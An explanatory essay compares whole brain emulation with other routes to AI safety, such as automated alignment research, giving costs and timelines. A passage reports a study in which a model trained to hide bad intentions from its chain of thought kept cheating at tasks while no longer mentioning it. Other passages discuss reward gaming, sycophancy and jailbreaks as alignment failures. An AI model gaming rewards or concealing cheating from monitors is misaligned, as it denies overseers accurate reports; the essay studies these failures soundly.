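# Alternatives to whole brain emulation as routes to AI safety, compared on cost and timelines

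## What was whole brain emulation meant to do for AI safety, and what could take its place?

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed technology for copying a human brain into software. The copy would be built from the brain's wiring and the behaviour of its cells, and would think and act as that brain would, including over long periods. Nobody has made one. People worried about the dangers of advanced AI took an interest because a powerful mind copied from a person might be safer than one built from scratch. Other routes could serve the same purpose, such as better training of AI, AI designs with safety built in, and ways of making people or institutions better at hard problems.

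Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but forecasters define the threshold differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, cited a survey of AI researchers and defined it as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. A forecaster who requires AI to match the best specialists is predicting a different and probably later event. Superintelligence usually means a mind far beyond any human's.

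Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. These aims can conflict, since a system could faithfully serve a malicious user. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe the danger as a catastrophe for humanity caused by AI systems whose goals do not match human values.

### From a brain to a running model

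*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the founding technical account, based on a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It sets out a roadmap with three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a software model, and simulating that model.

In a destructive scan, technicians would preserve the brain by freezing or vitrifying it, cut it into very thin slices and image the slices with an array of microscopes. Software would then trace the cells from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a complete map of the neurons and their connections. The workshop's consensus was that the images would have to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across.

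Running a wiring map as an emulation also requires the rules by which neurons respond and change. Finding these rules is called functionalisation, and it falls under the roadmap's interpreting step. The fast rules govern how a cell reacts to its inputs within milliseconds or seconds. The slow rules govern how connections strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish over hours and weeks, which is how a brain learns. A model with only the fast rules might behave plausibly for a short while, but it could form no new memories. This matters for every use in AI safety, because an emulated scientist could not work on a year-long project without remembering what she did the day before.

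Running the model takes enough memory to hold the state of the whole brain and enough processing power to update it at a useful speed. The emulation also needs a simulated body and probably a simulated environment.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation, which reproduces outward results, from emulation, which also reproduces their internal causes. Their central assumption is that emulating a brain requires little understanding of how it works as a whole. If the parts and the local rules are right, intelligence should appear whether or not anyone can explain it. This depends on what they call scale separation, which means that at some level of detail, modellers can replace everything smaller with a simplified description without losing anything that affects behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. In an informal poll, most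 of the experts at the workshop put the level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemistry inside cells, but no experiment had settled the question.

Their levels of success start with a parts list and a complete scan. Later levels include a model that shows basic brain activity, such as sleep and waking, and then one with the full range of human behaviour and learning. The level above that is an emulation of an individual, which keeps most of one person's memories and skills. Partial brain emulations, which reproduce only some of what makes brains capable, are a separate category. The hopes for AI safety mostly depend on the higher levels.

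### Three hopes, and where they came from

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap did not include AI safety among its reasons for pursuing emulation. They listed benefits to neuroscience, the economic effects of copyable brains, the prospect of personal backups, and a test of ideas in the philosophy of mind. They mentioned AI mainly to contrast it with emulation, which had a well-defined goal, while nobody had a clear measure of how far off AI was. They also named AI as a technology that might overtake emulation.

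The safety case developed later, in talks and online discussions among people who expected AGI to be dangerous by default. Anna Salamon gave one of the fuller statements of it in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. Bostrom examined the case more sceptically in *Superintelligence* (2014). Three separate hopes appear in this material, and the failure of one does not rule out the others.

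One hope is that whole brain emulation would produce a mind with human values from the start. Salamon argued that an AI could have a vast range of goals, that most of them would be fatal to people if something powerful pursued them, and that designing an AI with acceptable goals would take great precision. A copied person would already care about roughly what people care about. She conceded that people with human values also wage war, showing a slide of marching soldiers.

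*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, reports two doubts he raised there: preserving someone's values might take a more exact copy than making a useful worker would, and human nature is not clearly a desirable template. In an article published the same year as the book, Bostrom thought it likely that a cruder technology would come before the perfect one and produce a "distorted human-ish mind".

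Bradley and Saad describe a thought experiment in which a company builds an emulation called Emma by averaging the scans of thousands of volunteers. She goes through the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error before she can think coherently. The company then tests her values in staged situations, and when she chooses badly it erases her memory and adjusts her parameters. Bradley and Saad's main concern is that this treatment would wrong Emma, who is probably conscious. But the case also matters for the hope that emulations would inherit human values, because Emma's makers still have to align her. Since Emma copies nobody in particular, the case doesn't refute that hope, but it does show that the safety argument applies only to faithful copies of chosen individuals. A developer in a hurry might well build something less faithful.

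Another hope is that emulation could provide many copies of trusted people at a critical time. Software can run on faster hardware and on many machines at once, so a small group of careful researchers could become a very large and very fast one. Salamon gave the example of the atomic bomb, where by her account the United States was four years ahead of the next country. If the leader in a race to AGI had the same lead, and emulations running a thousand times faster than people, it would have four thousand years of thinking time for safety work. This figure depends almost entirely on the assumed speed. A hundredfold speedup would give four hundred years, and a fivefold speedup would give twenty.

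Salamon also pointed out that operators could save a person at peak productivity and restart from there, or test the same person repeatedly before trusting them with a role. She allowed that moral objections might rule this out. Later advocates extended the argument from research to supervision: if emulated people were cheap to consult, they could check an AI's decisions faster than any biological person could. All of these uses require copies that cost little to run, and they require emulating particular individuals, because the trust depends on a person's own judgement and character.

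The most ambitious hope was to develop superintelligence from a human mind. Developers would begin with a faithful copy of a person and improve it in steps. Supporters expected improvement to be gradual because the brain's organisation makes it hard to modify. Salamon compared it to spaghetti code, software too tangled to change safely. Slow improvement would leave time to notice problems, and if many people had been copied, the decent ones could restrain the others.

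But the tangle that slows improvement also makes its effects hard to predict. Salamon herself warned that brains can quickly become inhuman once someone starts editing them, and *Superintelligence 27* records Bostrom's similar point that people know much less about how modified emulations would behave than about ordinary ones. He also doubted that the change would be slow, and thought that if it were, several rival powers might emerge instead of one, which he considered a danger. So even someone convinced that a copied person would be trustworthy still has to defend the claim that the person would remain so after being enhanced.

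In all three hopes, AI built from scratch would still follow emulation, because emulated researchers could design AGI faster than biological ones could. Bostrom called this a second transition. He expected it to be less explosive than it would have been without emulation, and easier to control, because the minds in charge would be closer in speed and number to the new AI. He thought emulation would probably lower the risk of the initial transition, but the total risk was unclear once he included the second.

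### The jobs a substitute would have to do

Brain scanning aside, whole brain emulation was meant to do three things for AI safety. The first was to supply safe intelligence, meaning capable minds that people can trust, because emulations were expected to inherit human values and start from a human mind. The second was to supply more human problem-solving by copying researchers. The third was to gain time by turning a four-year lead into centuries of thought. The simplest way to gain time is to delay dangerous AI until the safety work is done.

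Whole brain emulation had alternatives from the beginning. In 2014 Bostrom suggested that perhaps the most attractive path to superintelligence was an indirect one, in which humanity would first improve its own biological cognition, for instance through genetic engineering, and reform its institutions so that groups reason better. He expected smarter people to bring AGI sooner, but thought this was worth accepting because more competent people would oversee its arrival. He did not think enhancement would let people keep up with machines. Among the direct paths, he preferred a mathematical approach to AI over copying the brain's methods, because it would force programmers to understand what they were building and might let them prove theorems about its behaviour.

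The present candidates are more varied. Some researchers try to align AI built much as companies build it now, and increasingly use AI systems to do the research, which is called automated alignment research. Others want designs that depend less on training going well. Guaranteed safe AI would use an explicit model of the world to check a system's outputs against a formal safety specification, and Scientist AI would explain and predict without having goals of its own. On the human side, reprogenetics would let parents choose or change the genomes of their future children, and brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) would read signals from the brain or send signals to it. A moratorium would enforce a halt to the development of more capable AI, without adding human or artificial intelligence.

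The table groups the routes by their main purpose and by whether they depend on neurotechnology, meaning tools that map, record from or write to the brain.

| Route | Main job | Depends on neurotechnology? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | All three, if the hopes hold | Yes |
| Current alignment methods, including automated alignment research | Safe intelligence | No |
| AI designed for safety (guaranteed safe AI, Scientist AI) | Safe intelligence | No |
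| Partial brain emulation | Safe intelligence, through what it teaches AI designers | Yes |
| Brain-computer interfaces | More human problem-solving | Yes |
| Reprogenetics | More human problem-solving | No |
| Training, drugs, tools and better institutions for adults | More human problem-solving | No |
| Moratorium | Time | No |

These categories overlap a little. Automated alignment research would multiply the labour available for safety work, much as copying emulated researchers would, provided that people can trust the AI systems doing it. A moratorium is most useful when people can use the extra time to pursue another route.

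Three of the five measures used to compare these routes are the cost to a first useful result, serial time and running cost. The cost to a first useful result is what someone must spend before the route does any of its job, which can be far less than the cost of the mature technology. Serial time is the part of a project's duration that more money cannot shorten, because one step must wait for another. For example, a child born after genetic selection has to grow up and be educated before she can contribute to research. Running cost is the cost of each unit of work once the route is working. It determines whether copied researchers would be cheap enough to use in large numbers.

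Strength of evidence depends on whether a claim was measured or guessed. Salamon's thousandfold speed-up, for example, was a premise of her argument, not a finding. The last criterion is the danger created along the way, since people building less safe systems can use knowledge from a half-finished project. Bostrom expected work on emulation to contribute to neuromorphic AI, which uses some of the brain's principles but doesn't copy any person, and so doesn't copy anyone's values.

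### Why the best route to have first can be a poor use of the next dollar

Salamon thought the world's chances would probably be better if emulation arrived before AGI. She was least sure about whether anyone could make it arrive first. She named three inputs to emulation: computer hardware, brain imaging, and the computational neuroscience needed to interpret the images. Funders would find it hard to speed up hardware. She thought neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, and so the place where money might help. But progress on any of the three would also speed up brain-like AI, and she did not claim to know whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more.

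Her uncertainty can be written as a rough calculation. The value of extra spending on a route is how much it raises the chance that the route is ready in time, multiplied by the good the route would then do, minus any harm the spending causes along the way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that having emulation first would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and that a grant raises the chance of this by 0.1 points. The grant then lowers the risk by 0.01 points. Suppose another route would cut the risk by only 1 point, but the same grant raises its chance of being ready in time by 5 points. The grant then lowers the risk by 0.05 points, five times as much, even though emulation would do more good if it were ready.

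Funding a promising route may achieve little because the remaining work is enormous, because other funders would have paid for it anyway, or because later and better tools will make today's results obsolete. It can also do more harm than good. In *Whole brain emulation*, 80,000 Hours points out that an emulation is itself a form of transformative AI, so speeding up its development would bring a dangerous change sooner. But 80,000 Hours also expects researchers to emulate simple animals well before humans, which would give society some warning and time to prepare.

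*Superintelligence 27* lists Bostrom's conditions for promoting emulation. They include pessimism about whether people can solve the control problem (keeping a superintelligent system safe) without emulation, and relatively little worry about neuromorphic AI and the second transition. Another condition is that emulation and AGI are likely to arrive close together. If AGI will come decades earlier, an extra grant for brain scanning will not change the order, even if it would have been good to have emulations first.

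## What would a human brain emulation cost, and when could it exist?

Max Schons, a physician who led a large review of the field in 2025, guesses in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the first convincing emulation of a human brain would cost tens of billions of dollars and appear by the late 2040s. He guesses that the first mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and appear in the 2030s. He calls these numbers optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, he writes, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 years for the human, which could delay a human emulation until the end of the century.

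His forecast also depends on someone first emulating a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, which he thinks would take three to eight years and about $100 million. His cost estimate is for emulating a generic human brain. Researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains, so he doesn't expect the first emulations to have any one person's memories or character. The plan to copy trusted researchers requires emulations that do, and he gives no price or date for those.

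The undated page *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives 2064 as Anders Sandberg's median date for the technology. The date falls within Schons's range, but it is a second-hand report of one person's judgement.

### What researchers can map, record and simulate today

Building an emulation requires recording neurons as they fire in a living animal, mapping the wiring of a dead animal's brain, and making a model that fits both. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviewed all three in five species. The table gives its main findings.

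| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons, for minutes | Brain and body together, with basic crawling |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing not yet checked | About 80% of the brain | Single circuits, such as eye control |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete male and female brains | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
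| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million neurons, at two readings a second | Detailed patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | About 100 neurons from one probe, during surgery | Full neuron count, with guessed wiring |

A wiring map is not enough to emulate a brain. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986. According to Schons, a single computer chip of that decade could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, several times more than the worm has. Yet no model reproduces everything the worm does, because nobody has the data to set the model's parameters. A map shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another or how that changes with experience.

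The worm's wiring map can also be misleading, because neurons release chemicals that spread outside their connections. When one team stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the response across 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often travelled differently from what the map predicted. Critics of emulation often cite the forty years of failure to emulate the worm. Schons fairly replies that the worm's small size doesn't make it easy to study, since it twists so much as it crawls that its neurons are harder to track than those of some much larger animals.

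The most successful model so far is of the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons from the wiring map. Each digital neuron adds up its inputs, fires when the total crosses a threshold, and resets. The team tuned only one number, the overall strength of a connection, so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors made the neuron that extends its feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. Of 164 other predictions compared with experiments on real flies, 91% were correct. This is strong evidence that wiring alone explains a good deal about some circuits. But the tests covered mainly feeding and grooming, the model's neurons do not fire unless stimulated, and the model cannot learn.

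In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The virtual fly walks, cleans its head and eats. The Decoder, in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, reported that the brain model came from the 2024 work and that Eon had not yet released the new part, the link to the body. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, researchers measured which neurons connect and at how many points, but another program predicted the type of each connection. The model also assumes the same threshold and timing for every neuron because nobody can measure these cell by cell.

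Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, which is much sooner than Schons expects. The main American mapping programme aims to have scanned only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, so Eon would probably have to work without a full wiring map. (Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 review, owns shares in Eon.)

SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a larger simulation, a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections that ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The team drew on databases of cell types and connections because no complete map of the connections in a mouse cortex exists. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that a Stanford group will spend five years collecting data to train a model of the human brain, and that questions about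 feasibility remain. Neither project supplies the missing measurements of how individual neurons affect one another across a whole brain.

Those measurements may never be complete in mammals. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record every neuron in a mouse, let alone a person. They propose to learn in small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, and then to predict the behaviour of mammalian neurons from dead tissue. The size of a connection reliably predicts its strength in mouse cortex, which gives this approach some support. No one knows whether it would work for a whole mammalian brain, and every date for a human emulation depends on whether it does.

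### The price of scanning one human brain

The human scan is the easiest part to price because the job is well defined. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's mistakes in tracing neurons. According to Schons, software from Google has since cut the human checking by a factor of about 80. He also points to a method from the research organisation E11 Bio that labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so software can tell neighbouring neurons apart. He expects a first mouse map to cost a few hundred million dollars or less if checking becomes almost automatic.

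Schons then multiplies by a thousand for the human brain, which gives about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each one after that. His forecast for a complete human emulation, of which the map is only one part, is lower, at tens of billions. Most of the difference is explained in a footnote, which says that the $100 billion assumes today's prices for microscopes and storage, whereas the forecast is for the late 2040s. He doesn't state how far he expects prices to fall, but the map would have to become several times cheaper for the two figures to agree. His tenfold margin of error would also cover the gap. The lower figure is best read as assuming cheaper equipment, so the higher one is more suitable for a project starting now.

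The same $100 billion appears in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo by the LessWrong user djbinder, who concludes that money spent on emulation before AGI is probably wasted. The memo starts from a mouse brain scan that occupies 20 electron microscopes for four years, or 80 microscope-years. The largest piece of mouse brain with dense wiring reconstructed is still one cubic millimetre, although the memo's wording suggests that somebody has already done the full scan. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger than a mouse's, so scanning one would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a higher figure of 30,000 electron microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years.

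djbinder assumes that a microscope costs $0.5–10 million and lasts three to five years. If each lasts four years, the scan would need about 48,000 microscopes, costing $24 billion to $480 billion before maintenance, so $100 billion is only a rough figure within that range.

Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper than electron microscopy. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to at least 16 times its original width, so that ordinary light microscopes can pick out single connections. The method also shows which proteins are at each connection, which electron microscopes mostly can't do. At the speed of the best demonstration so far, 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, longer than with electron microscopy. But another kind of light microscope already captures image points 56 times faster, and combining it with expansion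 would cut the total to about 16,000 microscope-years. At $250,000 each, the microscopes for a one-year scan would cost $4 billion.

Nobody has built that combination. The fast microscope achieves its speed at a resolution of about 250 nanometres, more than ten times too coarse for tracing every neuron. The $4 billion covers only the microscopes and one round of staining. Each round labels four to six kinds of protein, and a model might need more. Three or four rounds would raise the imaging cost to between $12 billion and $16 billion. The raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues give half that figure on their website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, apparently because they store one byte for each image point instead of two. Even after hundredfold compression, a year of cloud storage would cost about $2.4 billion, according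 to the memo.

That storage figure comes from the memo's appendices, as do the detailed calculations behind the costs given below for learning rules and for running an emulation. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, and djbinder describes them as rough. The arithmetic is mostly correct, but many of the inputs are guesses.

### Learning rules are the larger unknown

Even with a perfect scan, researchers would still have to find the fast and slow rules that neurons follow, a step called functionalisation. Scientists have spent decades testing the equations for the fastest rules, which describe how a neuron combines its inputs and fires. According to djbinder, the slower a rule acts, the less scientists know about it.

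One practical reason is that examining a connection in enough detail destroys the tissue, so a scientist can't look at the same connection a week later to see how it has changed. She can watch neurons in a dish more than once, but they may not behave as they would in a brain.

Small errors in the slow rules could matter a great deal. The memo's evidence comes mostly from medicine: antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and lost sleep disrupts memory by interfering with protein production. Yet people who lose a large piece of brain to injury can often still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore be coherent at first but develop a different temperament over months. I would not put much weight on the contrast, because the memo also cites benzodiazepines, sedatives that impair memory and act by strengthening fast inhibitory signals. Their effect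 suggests that errors in the fast rules could be harmful too.

Finding the slow rules would take many experiments. In each one, a laboratory would grow a neuron of a known type, stimulate it in a known way, preserve it after a set time, and read out its chemistry. The memo estimates that each measurement would cost $30–100. A million of them would cost about $100 million, which is small compared with the cost of the scan, while a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows which number is closer to what is needed, so the learning rules could be a minor item or the largest one in the budget. Researchers could instead simulate the molecules inside a connection, but that would currently cost between $20,000 and $2 million per measurement.

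This might be a one-time expense. If people differ mainly in their wiring and much less in their learning rules, the same rules would work for every later emulation.

### Why AGI would not deliver emulation at once

An AGI could speed up much of this work. It could trace neurons, design experiments and write better simulation software. It could not make chemistry go faster, and djbinder argues that three slow steps would remain, mostly one after another:

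1. Laboratories work out enough of the learning rules to build a model. Neurons take one to three months to mature in a dish before an experiment can begin.
2. Researchers scan and emulate at least one mouse to check the method. With an optimistic two-month cycle for each attempt, this adds several months.
3. Technicians scan the human brain. Preparing the tissue takes several weeks however much money they have, and a one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes of a kind that factories don't yet make.

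The mouse stage is hard to skip because scanning destroys the brain. If the team later discovered that it had failed to label an important protein, it could not rescan the same brain. The total time is about six months if everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment, but more realistically it is over a year.

In the memo, Schons argues that a superintelligence probably couldn't find a shortcut, since any method has to extract petabytes of detail from deep inside the brain. Today's scans of living brains are far too coarse or reach only a millimetre or so down. The argument is reasonable for known methods but weaker for unknown ones. Schons also doubts that AI would speed up the whole process as much as its individual steps, because so many of them depend on one another.

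If anything, a year looks short for the uses that matter most in AI safety. Testing whether an emulated person stays sane and recognisable through a year of work requires running the emulation for a subjective year. Even at five times human speed, that adds ten weeks, and a failure would send the team back to an earlier step.

### What an hour of emulated thought would cost

Running an emulation takes many GPUs, the chips that also run AI systems. The memo's estimates are in H100s, a common model with 80 gigabytes of memory. A simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and updating every connection at every step would take 400,000 to a million H100s. Nearly all of those updates would be unnecessary, because a typical neuron fires only about once a second. If the software updates a connection only when a signal reaches it, memory becomes the limit, since the chips must hold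 the current state of about 170 trillion connections. That takes 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, and djbinder uses 20,000 as the central figure.

At $2 an hour each, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. An emulation running at human speed would cost $40,000 per hour of work, and one running five times faster on the same chips would cost $8,000 per hour of work. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much. Running one emulation for a year would cost about $350 million.

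Schons also estimates 20,000 GPUs, but this agreement provides less support than it seems to. His figure assumes the simplest possible neurons, and both figures rely on the 2025 review, whose hardware estimates leave out long-term learning. The memo includes learning, which roughly doubles the memory needed, but saves memory in other ways, such as deleting many of the weakest connections. Nobody has shown that a brain model would behave the same without them. If every connection has to stay, the number of GPUs doubles to about 40,000 and the cost to $80,000 an hour.

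The speed is also doubtful. With 20,000 chips, each chip must update about 4.3 million neurons per tick, which takes around 11 microseconds. Running at five times human speed allows 20 microseconds per tick, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. Ten times human speed allows only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the update alone. A thousandfold speed-up, as in Salamon's example, would allow a tenth of a microsecond, less than a message takes to cross the network and return. Different hardware might change this, but adding more of the same chips would not help much.

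No one has come close to even human speed at this scale. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, at roughly 1/120th of real time. They inferred the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells. At that speed, the memo's fleet would cost $4.8 million for each hour of thought.

The strongest objection to these sums is that they use today's prices. If human emulation arrives in the late 2040s, hardware will have had twenty more years to improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of running an emulation halves every three years. After twenty years it would have fallen about a hundredfold, to $400 an hour, and at five times human speed an hour of work would cost $80. Emulated researchers would then be competitive with biological ones. Memory has improved more slowly than processing power, so the cost may fall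 more slowly than this. AI would also become cheaper on the same hardware. The memo estimates that 20,000 H100s could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current frontier model. Cost is therefore a strong objection to emulations in the first years after AGI, but a weaker one if AI development stops for decades.

### Could a cheaper copy do the same job?

Engineers might avoid most of the running cost by distilling the emulation, which means training a smaller neural network to reproduce what it does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10^15 operations a second might be enough to match the brain's cognitive work, hundreds of times fewer than the memo's detailed simulation requires. A single H100 can in theory do roughly that many, so a distilled emulation might cost a few dollars an hour to run.

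But distillation can't bring the date forward, because the full emulation has to exist first to serve as the teacher. The amount of training data needed depends on what the copy must reproduce. If engineers can train the network on the activity of separate brain regions, each second of emulation supplies a great deal of data, and djbinder thinks that copying a person's next few seconds of behaviour might be fairly cheap. Copying how a person's beliefs and loyalties develop over years is harder, since the examples may have to last for years too. At $8,000 to $40,000 an hour, each year of emulated life would cost $70–350 million. The emulated person, who may be conscious, would also have to live through that year to produce training data.

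A deeper difficulty for AI safety is that a distilled emulation may not act for the same reasons as the person, and the case for trusting an emulation was that it would. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentioned, it would probably invent one. A distilled emulation would learn from much richer data, but it would still be a network trained to match a person's outputs or some of her brain activity, with no guarantee that it works the same way inside. Engineers would have to test whether the copy's values held up in situations outside its training, which is the problem that developers of ordinary AI already face.

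## Can current alignment methods, increasingly carried out by AI, do the job instead?

AI companies already train their systems to be safe as well as useful. If the training works, it would supply the trustworthy minds that people hoped to get from whole brain emulation, without brain scanning. AI systems can also carry out some alignment research, which could serve emulation's other purpose of multiplying the number of researchers. This is already cheap and fast for problems where there is a good way to test solutions, but many of the problems that matter most for safety have no such test.

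### How developers train and check a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text. At that stage it can continue a doctor's advice or a swindler's letter equally well, so they have to train it further to behave like the doctor. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the main model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Because human comparisons are slow to collect, developers also write principles for good behaviour and use an AI model to judge answers against them.

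This training rewards answers that look good to a judge, so a model that has learned what the judge likes to hear can earn the same reward as an honest one. Developers therefore follow the training with tests designed to provoke lying, cheating or help with crimes. They also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and study its internal activity to find which patterns correspond to which ideas.

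These checks can interfere with one another, because training a model not to show a warning sign may remove the sign without fixing the problem. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who trained a model not to reveal bad intentions in its chain of thought. The model kept cheating at its tasks but stopped writing about it.

Each finished model helps its makers build the next one. Until recently this mostly meant writing code, but AI agents can now take on whole research projects if success is easy to measure.

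### One cycle of automated alignment research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten failures that already have public tests. They include deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The project came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel to fix a small open model that showed it. They repeated these steps for up to 48 hours:

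1. An agent proposes a method. It reads a survey of earlier research and the results that other agents have posted, ranks a few ideas, and writes up the best as a short paper before it has any results. AI monitors check that the code matches the paper and that it uses no test questions and no answers from a stronger model.
2. The agent runs the method, which means training the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
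3. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety tests and three tests of general ability. The agent sees the scores but never the questions.
4. The agents select what to build on next from a shared leaderboard. At the end, the researchers take the leading methods and pick the one that does best on another safety test, which the agents never knew about.

A typical proposal for sycophancy worked as follows. The small model answers a question, and a scripted user then disagrees. The agent collects one reply in which the model holds to its answer and another in which it gives way, and trains the model to prefer the first. The training minimises this quantity:

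loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(held) / p₀(held) ) − log( p(reversed) / p₀(reversed) ) ] )

Here p is the probability the model now gives to a reply, and p₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from its original behaviour. The loss falls as the model shifts towards the reply that held firm.

The score on each safety test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

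share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

One of the small models began with a score of 0.577 on a test for made-up claims, so raising it to 0.79 would close about half of the gap. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test, which falls sharply if they neglect any one test. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.35 but a geometric mean of only 0.23, and a single zero makes the score zero. Using several tests was important, because when Chen and colleagues let agents work on just one, the improvement did not carry over to others.

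### Ten known failures and 28 human researchers

The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden test, and the selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The selected methods did better in almost all of the audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and then grades the response. The Petri results are the most convincing because nobody had used them to choose the methods. The hidden tests closely resembled the visible ones. For example, a model that had learned not to lie under pressure was tested in new situations with pressure to lie, but not on whether it would lie when told to.

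For comparison, 28 people who had worked in AI safety for at least a year submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea without ever seeing how it scored, whereas the agents made about 150 scored attempts at each failure. Because the scores are noisy, the agents' best result is partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and passed the tests of general ability, but the people might have fixed this if they had seen their results once. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at the leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have come up with better ideas.

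They also started 30 runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference, so on these problems the agents did not need an expert to choose a direction for them. However, they mostly reworked ideas already in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of the same technique.

All ten fixes also made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. These methods passed the check on general ability only because it used too few questions to detect a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its later, narrower title fits the evidence better.

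The most ambitious trial used a much stronger target. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some but not most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it got the model to 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This comparison favors the agent, which had spent those 60 hours trying to improve the model's score on the same audit. The agent needed only about 2,400 training examples, while Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for one of its 2023 models. Nobody has tested whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

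### What a result costs

The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960 for each failure, less than the $1,200 for one person working eight hours. Training and scoring the small models would probably add a few hundred dollars at ordinary rental prices.

An earlier experiment included training costs and gave its human researchers time to iterate. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents working on how a weak model can teach a stronger one. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it could have with perfect teaching. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days.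 The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a total cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

If the two researchers worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, their week of work cost about $17,000. For roughly the same money, the agents closed four times as much of the gap. But when Anthropic tested the agents' best method on other tasks, it scored 0.94 on mathematics and only 0.47 on coding. It also produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full-scale training system.

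Emulated researchers would cost far more at today's prices, at $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of work. The cost of one hour at the higher rate would pay for Anthropic's whole experiment twice. Emulation could be worth that price only for work that the agents cannot do, or that people cannot trust them to do. Such work might lie in research that is not "outcome-gradable", meaning that no score settles whether an idea succeeded. In its technical account of the experiment, Anthropic describes the agents' task as outcome-gradable but says that most of today's alignment research is not.

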